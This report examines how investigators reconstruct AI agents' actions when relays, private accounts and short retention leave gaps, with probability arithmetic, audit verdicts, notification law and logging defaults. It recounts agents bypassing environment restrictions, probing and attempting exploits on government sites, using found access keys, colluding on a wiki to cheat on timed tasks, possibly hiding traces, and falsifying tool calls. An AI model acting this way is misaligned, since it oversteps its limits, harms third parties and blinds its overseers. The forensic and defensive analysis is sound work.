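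If an agent contacts a website directly, the website's log can record both the agent's network address and the item it requested. A relay splits these facts between two logs. The website's log has the item, the time and the relay's address. The relay's log, if one exists, has the agent's address or account, and perhaps the link the agent submitted. An investigator usually needs both logs to show that the agent requested the item.

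In the storage example, the agent sent its summary to an outside website through a relay. Suppose the website logged the summary's arrival from the relay at 2:03 p.m. If the relay logs each request's full destination, the investigator can probably find the matching entry at once. If it logs only the website's name and the time, several entries may match. When the relay sends the website r requests a second and their clocks may differ by up to w seconds, about 2 × r × w unrelated requests also match. At five requests a second and a possible difference of two seconds, the agent's request is one of about 21.

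Some relays pass the original requester's address on to the website in an extra field. An investigator can use this address only if the website logs that field, and a requester can sometimes supply a false one. If a request passes through several relays, one missing log can prevent the investigator from tracing it back to the agent.

A relay hides who made a request, but usually not what was requested. A hospital that logs reads of patient records can tell whether any left its server, even if it can't tell who received them. The exception is a relay that answers from a stored copy. If a web archive gives the agent a copy of a page it saved last week, the original website receives no request to log.

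### Why a relay may have nothing to hand over

An investigator who asks a relay about a request from three months ago may get nothing, even if the record still exists.

| The relay's practice | Does a record still exist? | Who might supply the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no logs by design | No | The agent's operator or the target |
| Deletes records within hours | Only if somebody saved a copy in time | The agent's operator or the target |
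| Shows records only to the account holder | Probably, until the relay deletes them | The account holder or the relay |
| Holds records but won't or needn't disclose them | Yes, until the relay deletes them | The relay, if the law compels it |

Some private networks and messaging tools advertise that they keep no logs, because their customers want privacy. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and even if it is true, the company may have payment records or error reports. Other services delete messages within hours to save space but may keep a separate log of connections for longer, so an investigator may want to ask about both.

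A service that shows records only to the account holder normally still stores them, but the account holder may be the agent. If the agent registered with a temporary email address, its operator may be unable to reset the password and would have to find the original in a transcript.

A company that holds useful logs usually has no duty to show them to an outside investigator. US law generally bars email and messaging providers from giving the contents of users' messages to private parties without consent. The investigator may therefore have to go through the police or a court, and the relay's logs may reach the end of their retention period before a decision is made.

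Deleting records quickly also limits how long a relay holds leaked data. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using third-party services. A relay that kept full copies of those requests would be useful to an investigator, but it would also hold the leaked data.

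### Asymmetric Security's 48-hour investigation

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rogue Agents Investigation* how far outsiders could get without private logs. Their team at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, spent 48 hours on the last weekend of September searching public data for activity by OpenAI-linked agents between March and September.

The agents appear to have had ordinary research tasks, such as looking up prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare or trade figures from a UN agency. When their own tools could not get the data, they used outside services to reach the web in ways their restricted environment was meant to prevent.

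Asymmetric listed 55 organisations that the agents had targeted and found that the data they retrieved was public in the vast majority of cases. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the agents probed the 55 websites, while Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, says that they accessed data from them. The weaker claim of probing is safer, because Majid and colleagues themselves claim only evidence of probing for four of the best-known targets, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

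The investigators found that agents had reached several staging environments, the test versions of websites where organisations try out changes. Some requests to these environments returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. The agents had also looked for exposed configuration files on one climate-data site, but the investigators found no evidence that they obtained any.

The investigators lost sight of the agents in three places:

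- A website-scanning service. Anyone can read the reports of its public scans, but from June 14 the agents began creating private accounts, which hid much of their later activity from outsiders.
- A temporary mailbox, which was set to expire after 48 hours.
- A notification service that by default deletes messages after 12 hours. The investigators could see signs that agents had used it to carry data away from websites, but not what the data was.

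The scanning service may still hold the private reports and could be asked to preserve them. The notifications are almost certainly gone. The Indian Express describes a burst of activity against Australian organisations from June 16 to 21. If the agents sent notifications during that burst and the service used its default setting, the last of them would have disappeared by June 22, more than three months before Asymmetric began to look. If an agent read a message, OpenAI may still have its contents in that agent's transcript.

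Majid and colleagues conclude that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data, though they did not find that the agents took any. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which retells a Financial Times article, Majid said that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning and that the affected organisations hold some records of their own.

Smalley reported on October 1 that no outside experts had confirmed the findings. The published account links to individual archived requests and scan reports, which outsiders can use to check parts of the findings, but not the parts about missing records.

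### Did the agents mean to hide?

Asymmetric could not establish whether the agents had used these services deliberately to cover their tracks or were reacting to the constraints of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The firm's co-founder Pippa Thompson told the Financial Times that the agents may have done so deliberately, but several headlines said outright that they had hidden their traces.

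Each choice has a possible innocent explanation. An account at the scanning service could unlock features that anonymous visitors didn't have. A temporary mailbox could receive the verification email that a new account requires. The agents may have chosen the notification service because their own tools could not download the data directly. In each case the missing record could be a side effect, since the service's privacy setting or deletion timer hides the evidence whatever the user's motive.

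The agents' transcripts could help decide between these explanations. If an agent wrote in its reasoning that public scans would expose it and then opened a private account, that would be good evidence of concealment. If it wrote that it had run out of free scans, the private account would look like a practical choice. Asymmetric has asked for further investigation using transcripts, tool calls, the target websites' internal logs and records from the services in between.

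### How OpenAI and the targets replied

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing its models' misaligned activity and notifying organisations when it identified a possible effect on their systems. It added that most of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks", such as opening public web pages.

That may well be true, but it describes what the agents were trying to do, not what they accessed. An agent on a routine task can still break into something, as the access to non-public files in Australia showed. OpenAI also prioritized notifying sites where its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise caused harm. A relay that worked normally throughout might not be in that first group.

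The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed private information. It is in a better position than Asymmetric to know, because it can check its own logs, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot verify its statement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to requests for comment.

The US Department of Education, which agents had also targeted, said it had observed no impact on its services. This statement is narrower than the commission's, since a website can keep running normally while someone copies its data.

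### What the relays themselves preserved

The services that hid the agents from their targets also preserved much of the public evidence. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) recovered about 30,000 scans from the public reports of a scanning service and published the work through Transluce, an AI research group, as *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The records show agents using the service from at least March 6, 2026, about two months before the earliest previously reported activity. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025, and similar scans continued until September 16.

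Three groups of scans contained attempts to exploit weaknesses in the University of New Mexico's digital library, the US statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. None appears to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues say that the public records are incomplete and that an attempt could have succeeded through a private scan or another route.

The dates give a reason to take that caveat seriously. The attempts on the Australian site took place on June 20 and 21, about a week after agents had started to open private accounts. The attempts on the two American sites took place in May, before any of the private accounts that Asymmetric describes, so the public record of those is probably more complete. (An agent could still have used some other service.)

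*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a second Transluce report, draws on a public web archive that agents had used as a relay. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to look up school statistics. The requests included a simple hacking attempt, which failed. The researchers told the department on September 25, 100 days later. If the department kept its logs for 90 days, its record of the requests would have been deleted by then, while the archive still had copies.

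The same archive captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained hacking attempts that apparently failed. Most of the others were searches related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Across both datasets, the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

Agents also left evidence on a little-used German-language wiki, where they swapped answers and techniques during timed research tasks. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, presents about 18,000 posts. A site administrator had treated many of the agents' pages like spam and deleted them, but the researchers rebuilt most of them from the edit history.

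The researchers could not recover every page because the main wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and another saved only those longer than 100. A one-line answer to a question could easily be shorter than these limits, so the missing edits may include some of the clearest examples of cheating. The researchers also had only what the agents wrote on the sites, not the reasoning behind it, which stayed with OpenAI.

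One unusual source was a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime statistics, along with somebody's access key, in a log that anyone could read. The agents had found such keys on the open web, so the crime-statistics site's own records might have pointed to the key's owner.

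| Kind of service | What outsiders recovered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Website scanner | About 30,000 public scans | Private scans |
| Web archive | More than 200,000 requests to one US site and 899 to one Canadian site | The identity of whoever requested each copy |
| Wiki | About 18,000 posts | Short edits on some deleted pages; the agents' reasoning |
| University statistics page | Queries and an access key | The results of the queries |
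| Notification service | Signs that agents had sent data | The messages, after 12 hours by default |
| Temporary mailbox | Signs that agents had used one | The messages, after 48 hours |

### Why the counts of affected sites differ

After the wiki report came out in early September, other researchers searched for more sites, and several totals appeared within about a week. Nolan reported at least 12 new websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported at least 14, found by a group of volunteers, and said that the wiki researchers had added 10 sites to their own report. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a Reuters article in The Express Tribune, reported more than 10 from six independent investigations, while Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18.

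These figures can't be added together, since the groups probably found many of the same sites. They also can't be compared directly with Asymmetric's 55, because the September counts mostly covered places where agents had left messages, whereas Asymmetric counted organisations whose websites the agents had targeted. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it had notified. OpenAI anonymises the case summaries it publishes, so outsiders can't check how many of their own finds are included in that figure.

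Overlap between independent lists would be more useful than the totals. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one group finds a sites, another finds b, and m sites are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is:

a × b / m

Suppose two groups found 14 and 18 sites. If 12 were on both lists, the estimate would be 21, and the groups would have found nearly everything between them. If only six were on both, it would be 42, and they would have missed 16. (The overlaps are invented, as the news reports do not give any.)

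The real number would probably be higher than such an estimate. The formula assumes that every site is equally easy to find and that the groups search independently, but many researchers started from the same wiki data and looked for the same names and phrases. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent, told it to look for these names and phrases, and was sharing new sites within hours. Groups that search this way will tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

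More fundamentally, researchers could find agents only where a service had published its records, as the scanner, the archive, the wiki and the statistics page all did. An agent that used a service with private logs, or with none, would not appear in anyone's count. The outside totals are therefore minimums for sites with any agent activity, provided the researchers attributed that activity correctly.

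### Who ran the agents?

Attribution through a relay has to rely on clues in the request or message itself. One clue was the names that agents gave themselves, of which the wiki researchers counted more than 3,700. Many combined OpenAI's name with a word about the task and a date. Such names help to connect posts on different sites, especially when the same unusual name appears on both. They are weak evidence of who ran the agents, because anybody can type "OpenAI" into a name field. A name that first appeared after the researchers published their data is weaker still, since a prankster could have copied the style.

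Network addresses provided another clue, since 98.5% of roughly 17,000 agent edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses. But many other companies use Azure too. If, for illustration, 98% of OpenAI's agents and 25% of everyone else's ran on Azure, an Azure address would multiply the odds in favour of OpenAI by about four. Each further Azure edit would not multiply the odds by four again, because a single operator could have run every agent from the same cloud.

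The wiki researchers also had better evidence. Minutes after an edit came from an Azure address, the same page usually received a request from an address belonging to OpenAI's web-fetching tool. The tool is also a kind of relay, but OpenAI publishes its addresses. This links the agents to OpenAI's models, though a customer rather than OpenAI could have been operating them.

collusion.wiki argues against a customer on the grounds that the operation was large and expensive, ran for about six weeks, and included behaviour that OpenAI's safeguards for outside users would probably have blocked. Addresses registered to OpenAI's offices also began to visit the agents' pages on June 21, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, which no amount of address-matching could have established as firmly.

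Researchers then used the confirmed case to attribute others. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not make the same direct link for the University of New Mexico, and they did not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to OpenAI. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the newly found message sites to any company.

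An independent researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, counted more than 16,000 scans of a UN trade-statistics site between April 13 and June 19 and judged it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, the evidence included labels in the requests and a connection to a wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. This response does not confirm that OpenAI operated the agents, although TechRadar took it to imply some form of ownership.

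Behaviour has become a weaker clue to whose agent was responsible as more companies' agents act alike. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from October that models from MiniMax, xAI and the maker of GLM had tried to get past website restrictions during runs of public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions. Another volunteer found a series of newspaper searches made through a scanning service but could not identify the model or its operator.

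In the Department of Education case, the requests match a question in a public benchmark from Google, so any company testing an agent on that benchmark might send it to the same statistics. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", but those are only around a twentieth of the total, and whoever sent them could choose the tag. The archive could narrow down who sent the requests if it still has the addresses they came from. OpenAI could also search its transcripts for the same tags, and a match on the exact text and time would be far stronger evidence than the "oai" prefix alone.

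## What can be concluded when no record is found

After several of the 2026 incidents, people searched for traces of an agent's action and found none. How much that shows depends on how likely the action seemed before the search and how likely it was, if it happened, to leave a record that the search would find.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

Let π be the probability, before any search, that an agent read a particular file. Let q be the probability that such a read would have left a record the investigator would find. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the agent read the file and the search missed it, which has probability π(1 − q), or the agent never read the file, which has probability 1 − π. These add up to 1 − πq, so after an empty search the probability that the agent read the file is:

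π(1 − q) / (1 − πq)

Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 files and the investigator thinks the agent read about 300 of them, so π = 0.3 for each file.

- If q = 0, the search finds nothing for any file, and the probability stays at 30%.
- If q = 0.5, the search finds 150 of the reads. That leaves 850 files without a record, of which the agent read 150, or about 18%.
- If q = 0.99, the search finds 297 of the reads. That leaves 703 files, of which the agent read three, or about 0.4%.

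The starting probability comes from all the evidence except the log, such as the agent's task and the credentials it held. In the storage example, the client might start at 90% rather than 30% for the files whose passages it found on a website.

| Probability before the search (π) | After an empty search, q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
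| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

If an investigator thought a read was 90% likely before searching, there is still an 8% chance that it happened after a search of even a very good log finds no record. When other evidence of a read is strong, finding no record is partly a sign that something went wrong with the log.

Two investigators may never agree on π, which is a matter of judgement, but they have a better chance of agreeing on q because they can look up the settings and test the log.

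### Breaking q into parts

An investigator will find a record only if the action meets the five conditions for recoverability (contact, recording, selection, survival and attribution) and the search looks in the right place. If p1 to p5 are the probabilities of the five conditions, each given that the ones before it hold, and s is the probability that the search finds a record that meets them all, then:

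q = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × s

If any one of these is zero, q is zero, and an empty search gives the investigator no new information. The table applies this to four versions of the storage example, with π at 30%.

| What the client had | What fails | q | Probability of a read after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | Recording | 0 | 30% |
| File-level logging, but a 30-day log searched after five weeks | Survival | 0 | 30% |
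| File-level logging, but a search of CloudTrail's Event history only | The search | 0 | 30% |
| File-level logging, a surviving log and a full search | Nothing completely | 0.92 | 3% |

For illustration, the last row assumes a 99% chance that the system recorded and kept the entry, a 95% chance that the entry points to the agent, and a 98% chance that the search finds it. The client in the third row did everything right until the search, but its empty result is no stronger evidence than that of a client with default settings.

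If a search finds that a relay service read the file, the client should count that as a record and report that somebody read the file, even if it can't name the agent.

When 40 searches all depend on the same logging setting, finding nothing in all of them can provide little more evidence than finding nothing in one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that file-level logging was working on the day, and that a working log would show each read with a probability of 99%. The chance of missing a read of any one file is then about 11%. The chance of missing reads of all 40 is still about 10%, because if logging was off, the log is missing every read. If the misses were independent, that chance would be practically zero. If the prior probability π that the agent read the whole set is 30%, finding no record for any of the 40 files lowers it to about 4%, and searching for more files from the same bucket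 would barely reduce it further.

The client would learn more by checking whether the log was working. If an employee opened files from the same bucket that afternoon, the log should contain those reads. If it does, the main reason to doubt the log is gone. The employee's action has to be similar to the one in question, though, because a log can record some actions or folders and not others. An upload to a different folder would prove very little.

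An investigator who doesn't know q, the chance that an action would have left a record they would find, can only give a range for the probability that it happened. If q could be anything from 0 to 0.99, a 30% starting probability becomes something between 0.4% and 30% when no record is found. The outside researchers who studied agents' public scans had less uncertainty, because their q was zero for anything an agent did through a private scan.

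### Why one record can refute a claim that silence can't support

An operator whose agent is under suspicion usually wants to claim more than a low probability, such as that a person approved every email the agent sent outside the company. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that contradicting such a claim can take far less evidence than supporting it.

Zhao first asks for the claim in a form that somebody can check. It has to name the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor then finds the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. The central argument compares two possible histories:

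1. In the first, the agent sends two emails. A person approved both, and the agent logs both.
2. In the second, the agent sends the same two emails and a third that nobody approved. It logs only the first two.
3. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

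A second record can show which of the two histories occurred. Suppose every outgoing email has to pass through a mail gateway that another team runs. The gateway's log contains the third email only if the agent sent it. If the email is in that log, and the approval server's complete log has no approval for it, the auditor can declare the claim contradicted. One such email is enough to contradict the claim, even if many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email, and then has to match every email to an approval.

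One genuine log entry for a read refutes the claim that the agent read none of the files in the client's bucket. The default log can't support that claim, because it would look the same whether the agent had read 40 files or none.

Contradicting a claim can also depend on a missing record. An auditor can infer that an approval never happened from its absence in the approval log, but only if the log is complete for that period. In Zhao's teaching example, a company loses an hour of its approval log in a storage migration, and an email sent during that hour has no surviving approval. The correct verdict on the email is "undecidable", because somebody may have approved it. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

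The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their own records but never invent them. It also assumes that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems, that the audited side can't alter those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

METR found that real agents have falsified tool calls, which breaks the first of these assumptions. This weakens the part of the result about contradicting a claim, because an action that appears only in the agent's log might be invented. Supporting a claim becomes no easier, because if agents can invent entries as well as omit them, even more histories fit the same log.

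Zhao answers three objections. The first is that a signed, tamper-evident log should be enough. A signature can show that nobody altered the entries after the agent wrote them, but not that the agent logged everything it did (an experiment with deliberately falsified agent logs also suggests this). The second is that a person should approve each action individually. Zhao replies that constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking, and that one approval for a defined batch of documents is just as easy to check. The third is that Article 12 of the EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. It does, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

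These verdicts are stricter than the probabilities above. A rule that must never be wrong has to return "undecidable" even at q = 0.99, where the formula might give 0.4%. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), which auditors use to reach conclusions without perfect records. The probability is the better guide for a client deciding whom to warn. A company announcing that something never happened should meet Zhao's standard or make a weaker claim. The method is untested, since Zhao invented the example's records to teach it.

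### Asking a language model to fill the gap

Investigators increasingly use language models to read logs, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts. A model can find entries quickly, but it may also add a connection that the records don't contain. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in 64 cases.

The cases came from saved runs of AgentDojo Banking, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks at a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". In one case the agent read a bill that contained an account number and then sent money to that account, citing "in-3". Only a separate table matching labels to records could establish that "in-3" was the bill, though a person reading the log would naturally assume it was. The researchers could include or withhold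 this table.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read the cases. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could tell without the table which record the agent had cited, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

| The 28 cases that needed the table | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: named a source without support | 26 | 21 |
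| Unsupported answers that matched the full record | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: correct and supported | 24 | 21 |
| With the table: still unsupported | 4 | 5 |

Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the account number or other value in question in all 64 cases, so poor reading doesn't explain its result. It concluded more than those records supported. Replacing the labels with meaningless codes reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

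Sonnet's guesses are dangerous in an investigation because most of them were right. An evaluation that only compared answers with the full record would have scored 22 of the 26 as successes, but an investigator without that record would have 26 equally confident statements and no way to tell which four were false.

A second model offers less protection than it might seem to. In 11 of the 64 cases, both models gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to match the full record. Neither model had the table, so their agreement couldn't have come from evidence. They probably made the same plausible guess.

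Adding the table helped a lot but didn't make the models reliable. Across all 64 cases, each model still gave 15 answers that the evidence didn't justify, including some refusals to answer when the evidence was sufficient. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors on the same material. Yun and colleagues tested one simulated environment, with 13 tasks and one answer per condition, and the missing links were ones they had removed. Their figures therefore don't measure how often links are missing in real cases, or how well human investigators would do.

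A model's guess about a missing event is at best an estimate of π. If a model gives a read a 30% probability and an investigator lists it in the timeline as an event, the timeline presents it as certain. A model can still suggest what might have happened and which record would confirm it. Someone should then check for that record, with a simple program where possible, and mark any entry without one as an inference. Investigators should also keep the tables that link identifiers to records when they copy or shorten a log, because without them a reader can't check which record an entry refers to.

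### How the law allocates the doubt

An organisation that can't tell whether an agent read somebody's data may still have to decide whether to notify that person. The US and European rules start from different points, but both treat doubt about whether access happened separately from doubt about how serious it was.

The US federal regulation *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009) presumes a breach when someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses protected health information without permission, unless the hospital or other covered organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation has to consider at least four factors: the kind of information and how easily it identifies people, who obtained it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

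Suppose a hospital's log shows that an agent queried its patient database without permission, but not which patients the query returned. The presumption of a breach applies, and the missing detail counts against the hospital, which can't use that gap as evidence that nobody saw a particular patient's record. A separate provision puts the burden on the hospital to prove either that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred.

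A second hospital logs no queries at all and has no other sign that an agent reached its database. The presumption of a breach doesn't apply there, because it requires unauthorised access, and the rule doesn't presume access from a missing log. The hospital with worse records could therefore have fewer duties. The rule limits this advantage by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't avoid its duties by ignoring warnings. But the eCFR text doesn't tie diligence to keeping any particular log.

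No later than 60 days after discovering a breach, a hospital must notify everyone whose information it reasonably believes was accessed. The rule doesn't set a percentage for reasonable belief. According to the US health department's page *Breach Notification Rule*, similar Federal Trade Commission rules cover companies that offer personal health records.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) interprets "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may first investigate briefly, but it must have measures in place to establish promptly whether a breach has happened. An organisation with no useful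 logs may therefore also have to explain why it lacked such measures.

In one example in the guidelines, an organisation loses an unencrypted USB key. It has to notify because losing the data is itself a breach, even though it often can't find out whether anyone opened the files. That reasoning doesn't apply when an agent reads a file, because the file stays where it was. Without some evidence of the read, the organisation has to ask whether it is reasonably certain that someone gained access.

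Once an organisation has established a breach, the EDPB advises it to notify the regulator if it is unsure about the risk to people. It can send the details in stages, and faces no penalty if the incident turns out not to be a breach. If it decides not to notify, it should write down why. The GDPR sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected, which is required only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

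The threshold for notifying regulators may also rise. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states' governments had agreed a position on simplifying these rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under that position, organisations would notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The position isn't law, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that, as of November 24, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The extra day would help an organisation find and copy logs, but with the higher threshold, regulators might never hear of some cases in which the organisation can't establish what an agent read.

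### Needless notices

A read can leave no record, but an organisation that treated every missing record as access and notified everybody would send mostly needless notices. For example, if the client's bucket holds one file on each of 500 people and the agent read 40 files, 460 of the 500 notices would go to people whose files it didn't read. People who receive many such notices may stop reading them. The EDPB gives this fatigue as a reason for the higher threshold for notifying individuals, and LexBlog notes that some regulators and commentators have acknowledged over-reporting.

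The reply is right about organisations with good logs. At π = 0.3 and q = 0.99, the agent read only about four in every 1,000 files without a record, so notifying all 1,000 people would produce about 996 needless notices. With q = 0, it read about 300 in every 1,000, so a client that notified everyone would still send many needless notices, but one that notified no one would leave about 300 people unaware that an agent had read their data.

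Whether to notify depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If failing to warn someone does 20 times as much harm as a needless notice, notifying does less expected harm whenever the probability of access exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. With π at 30%, the client should notify at q = 0 and q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.99. If the files contain only office addresses, a missed notice might do no more harm than a needless one, and the threshold would be 50%.

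A fixed rule in either direction would also give organisations the wrong incentive. If finding no record always counted as access, a company that paid for complete logs would have to send as many notices as one with none. If it never did, a company without logs would send the fewest notices. When the decision depends on q, better logs let a company show that it doesn't need to notify most people.

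An organisation can tell a regulator, or ask another company to save its logs, while it is still deciding whether to write to individuals. These notices take little effort and don't wear out the people who receive them.

### Wording the findings

An investigator's report should assign each action one of three findings and give the reason. The findings correspond roughly to Zhao's three verdicts, except that each applies to a single action rather than a claim about many.

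| Finding | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A genuine record of the action that points to the agent | "The agent downloaded the payroll file on May 3. The log entry names the session that its operator assigned to it." |
| Excluded | A log that would have shown the action, evidence that the log was working and complete for the whole period, and a full search | "The agent did not download the payroll file from the bucket between May 1 and May 5. File-level logging covered the bucket throughout, the log shows known staff downloads from each day, and a search under every credential the agent held found none by the agent." |
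| Not determinable | A statement of which condition failed and which record would settle the question | "The client cannot determine whether the agent read the 40 files, because it had not switched on file-level logging. The agent's transcript could settle this. The client asked the operator for it on May 25." |

"Excluded" should be the hardest finding to reach. It is safest when q is very close to 1 and nothing else points to the action. Even at q = 0.99, the client that found its own text on a website shouldn't exclude a read of those files, because the chance of one is still 8%. Before searching the records, the investigator should decide which ones would be sufficient, so that the result doesn't influence the standard.

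Investigators should conclude no more than the evidence supports. If a log shows a download, they should report that the agent's session downloaded the file, not that the model read it. If several people share the account in the log, investigators should name only the account. When a file could have left by two routes, such as a direct download and a copy through a relay service that answers requests from its own store, the second is still possible after the first is ruled out.

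A finding also needs a date and a list of the records behind it, because later evidence can change it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI first reported that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, then revised that report. If it had instead reported "Not determinable as of September 10, because the review is not finished," Services Australia would have known to keep looking.

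## Which logging defaults would record agents' actions

An investigator often has to write "not determinable" because the log that would have settled the question was switched off. An organisation can prevent this by changing its defaults before an incident. Each gap needs a different change, and each change still leaves some actions unrecorded.

| Gap | Default that would narrow it | What would still escape |
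|---|---|---|
| Unlogged reads | Log every read of sensitive resources, and every read by an account marked as an agent's | Reads of ordinary files by an agent with borrowed credentials |
| Sampling | Keep every event from marked agents | Packets in network samples; records lost when a buffer fills |
| Work on the agent's own machine | Send records of tool calls, file operations and program starts to a system the agent can't alter | Lookups and calculations in a program's memory |
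| Relay services | Log each request at a gateway on the operator's network before it leaves | Content the gateway can't decrypt; traffic that takes another route |

### Which reads to log

Logging reads by resource and logging them by account can each record reads that the other misses. Suppose the client logs every read in the buckets it considers sensitive and every read by agents' accounts, but an employee has saved a password in a text file in an ordinary bucket. If an agent opens the file using its own marked account, the account rule records the read. If the agent uses an employee's token, the read is attributed to the employee, and only the rule for sensitive buckets could have recorded it, had the file been in one.

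The organisation marks an agent by giving it its own account or role. If the logging product can't select events by account, the organisation can confine its agents to certain buckets and log every read there. A more cautious default logs all accounts except those of a few well-understood programs, such as the one that serves a website's images. Those programs often produce most of the traffic, so excluding them makes the log much smaller, and it would still include a new agent that nobody had remembered to mark.

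The same marking can exempt agents' requests from sampling. Suppose a web service receives 1,000 requests a second, logs 1% of them, and gets 2% of its traffic from marked agents. If it logged all the agents' requests, it would record about 30 requests a second instead of 10, still only 3% of its traffic. The mark has to arrive with the request so that the sampler can check it before keeping or dropping the request.

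Routers that sample packets generally can't read such a mark, because encryption hides it. An operator could instead give its agents their own network addresses and log all traffic from those addresses. An exemption also doesn't prevent records from being lost when a buffer fills. Preventing that loss requires a separate queue for agents' records, or a setting that makes the agent wait until the log has caught up.

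### What logging reads would cost

At AWS's price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, a million logged reads cost $1. Suppose a hospital group's buckets receive 2 billion reads a month, mostly of images for its website. The few buckets that hold patient records receive 30 million of those reads. The group's agents make 5 million, including 1 million in the patient buckets.

| What the group logs | Reads logged per month | Monthly fee | Yearly fee |
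|---|---|---|---|
| All buckets | 2 billion | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Patient buckets only | 30 million | $30 | $360 |
| Patient buckets, plus every read by a marked agent | 34 million | $34 | $408 |

Storage costs extra. If each entry takes 1,500 bytes, logging all buckets produces about 3 terabytes a month before compression, compared with 51 gigabytes for the patient buckets and agents together. Many security-monitoring products also charge by the volume of logs they take in, and that charge can exceed the AWS fee.

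Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to logging every read, but a weak one to logging agents' reads. Even an agent stuck in a loop, making 100 reads a second for 30 days, would add only about $259. Logging only sensitive files would save much less, though, at a company where those files are also the busiest.

### How a gateway records a request

An outbound gateway is a server through which an operator sends all its agents' traffic to the outside world. It sees each request before a relay service can replace the agent's address with its own. In the storage example, the consultant's agent sent its summary to a website through a relay. With a gateway, this would happen as follows:

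1. The agent's software prepares the request. The machine's network settings allow connections only to the gateway, so the request goes there.
2. The gateway identifies the agent, preferably from a credential that the operator issued for this run alone.
3. The gateway decrypts the request. To make this possible, the operator has already installed a certificate on the agent's machine, so that the agent's software accepts the gateway in place of the relay.
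4. The gateway writes an entry with the time, the run, the relay's address, the size of the message and the final destination that the agent gave the relay. It stores the message too, or a hash of it.
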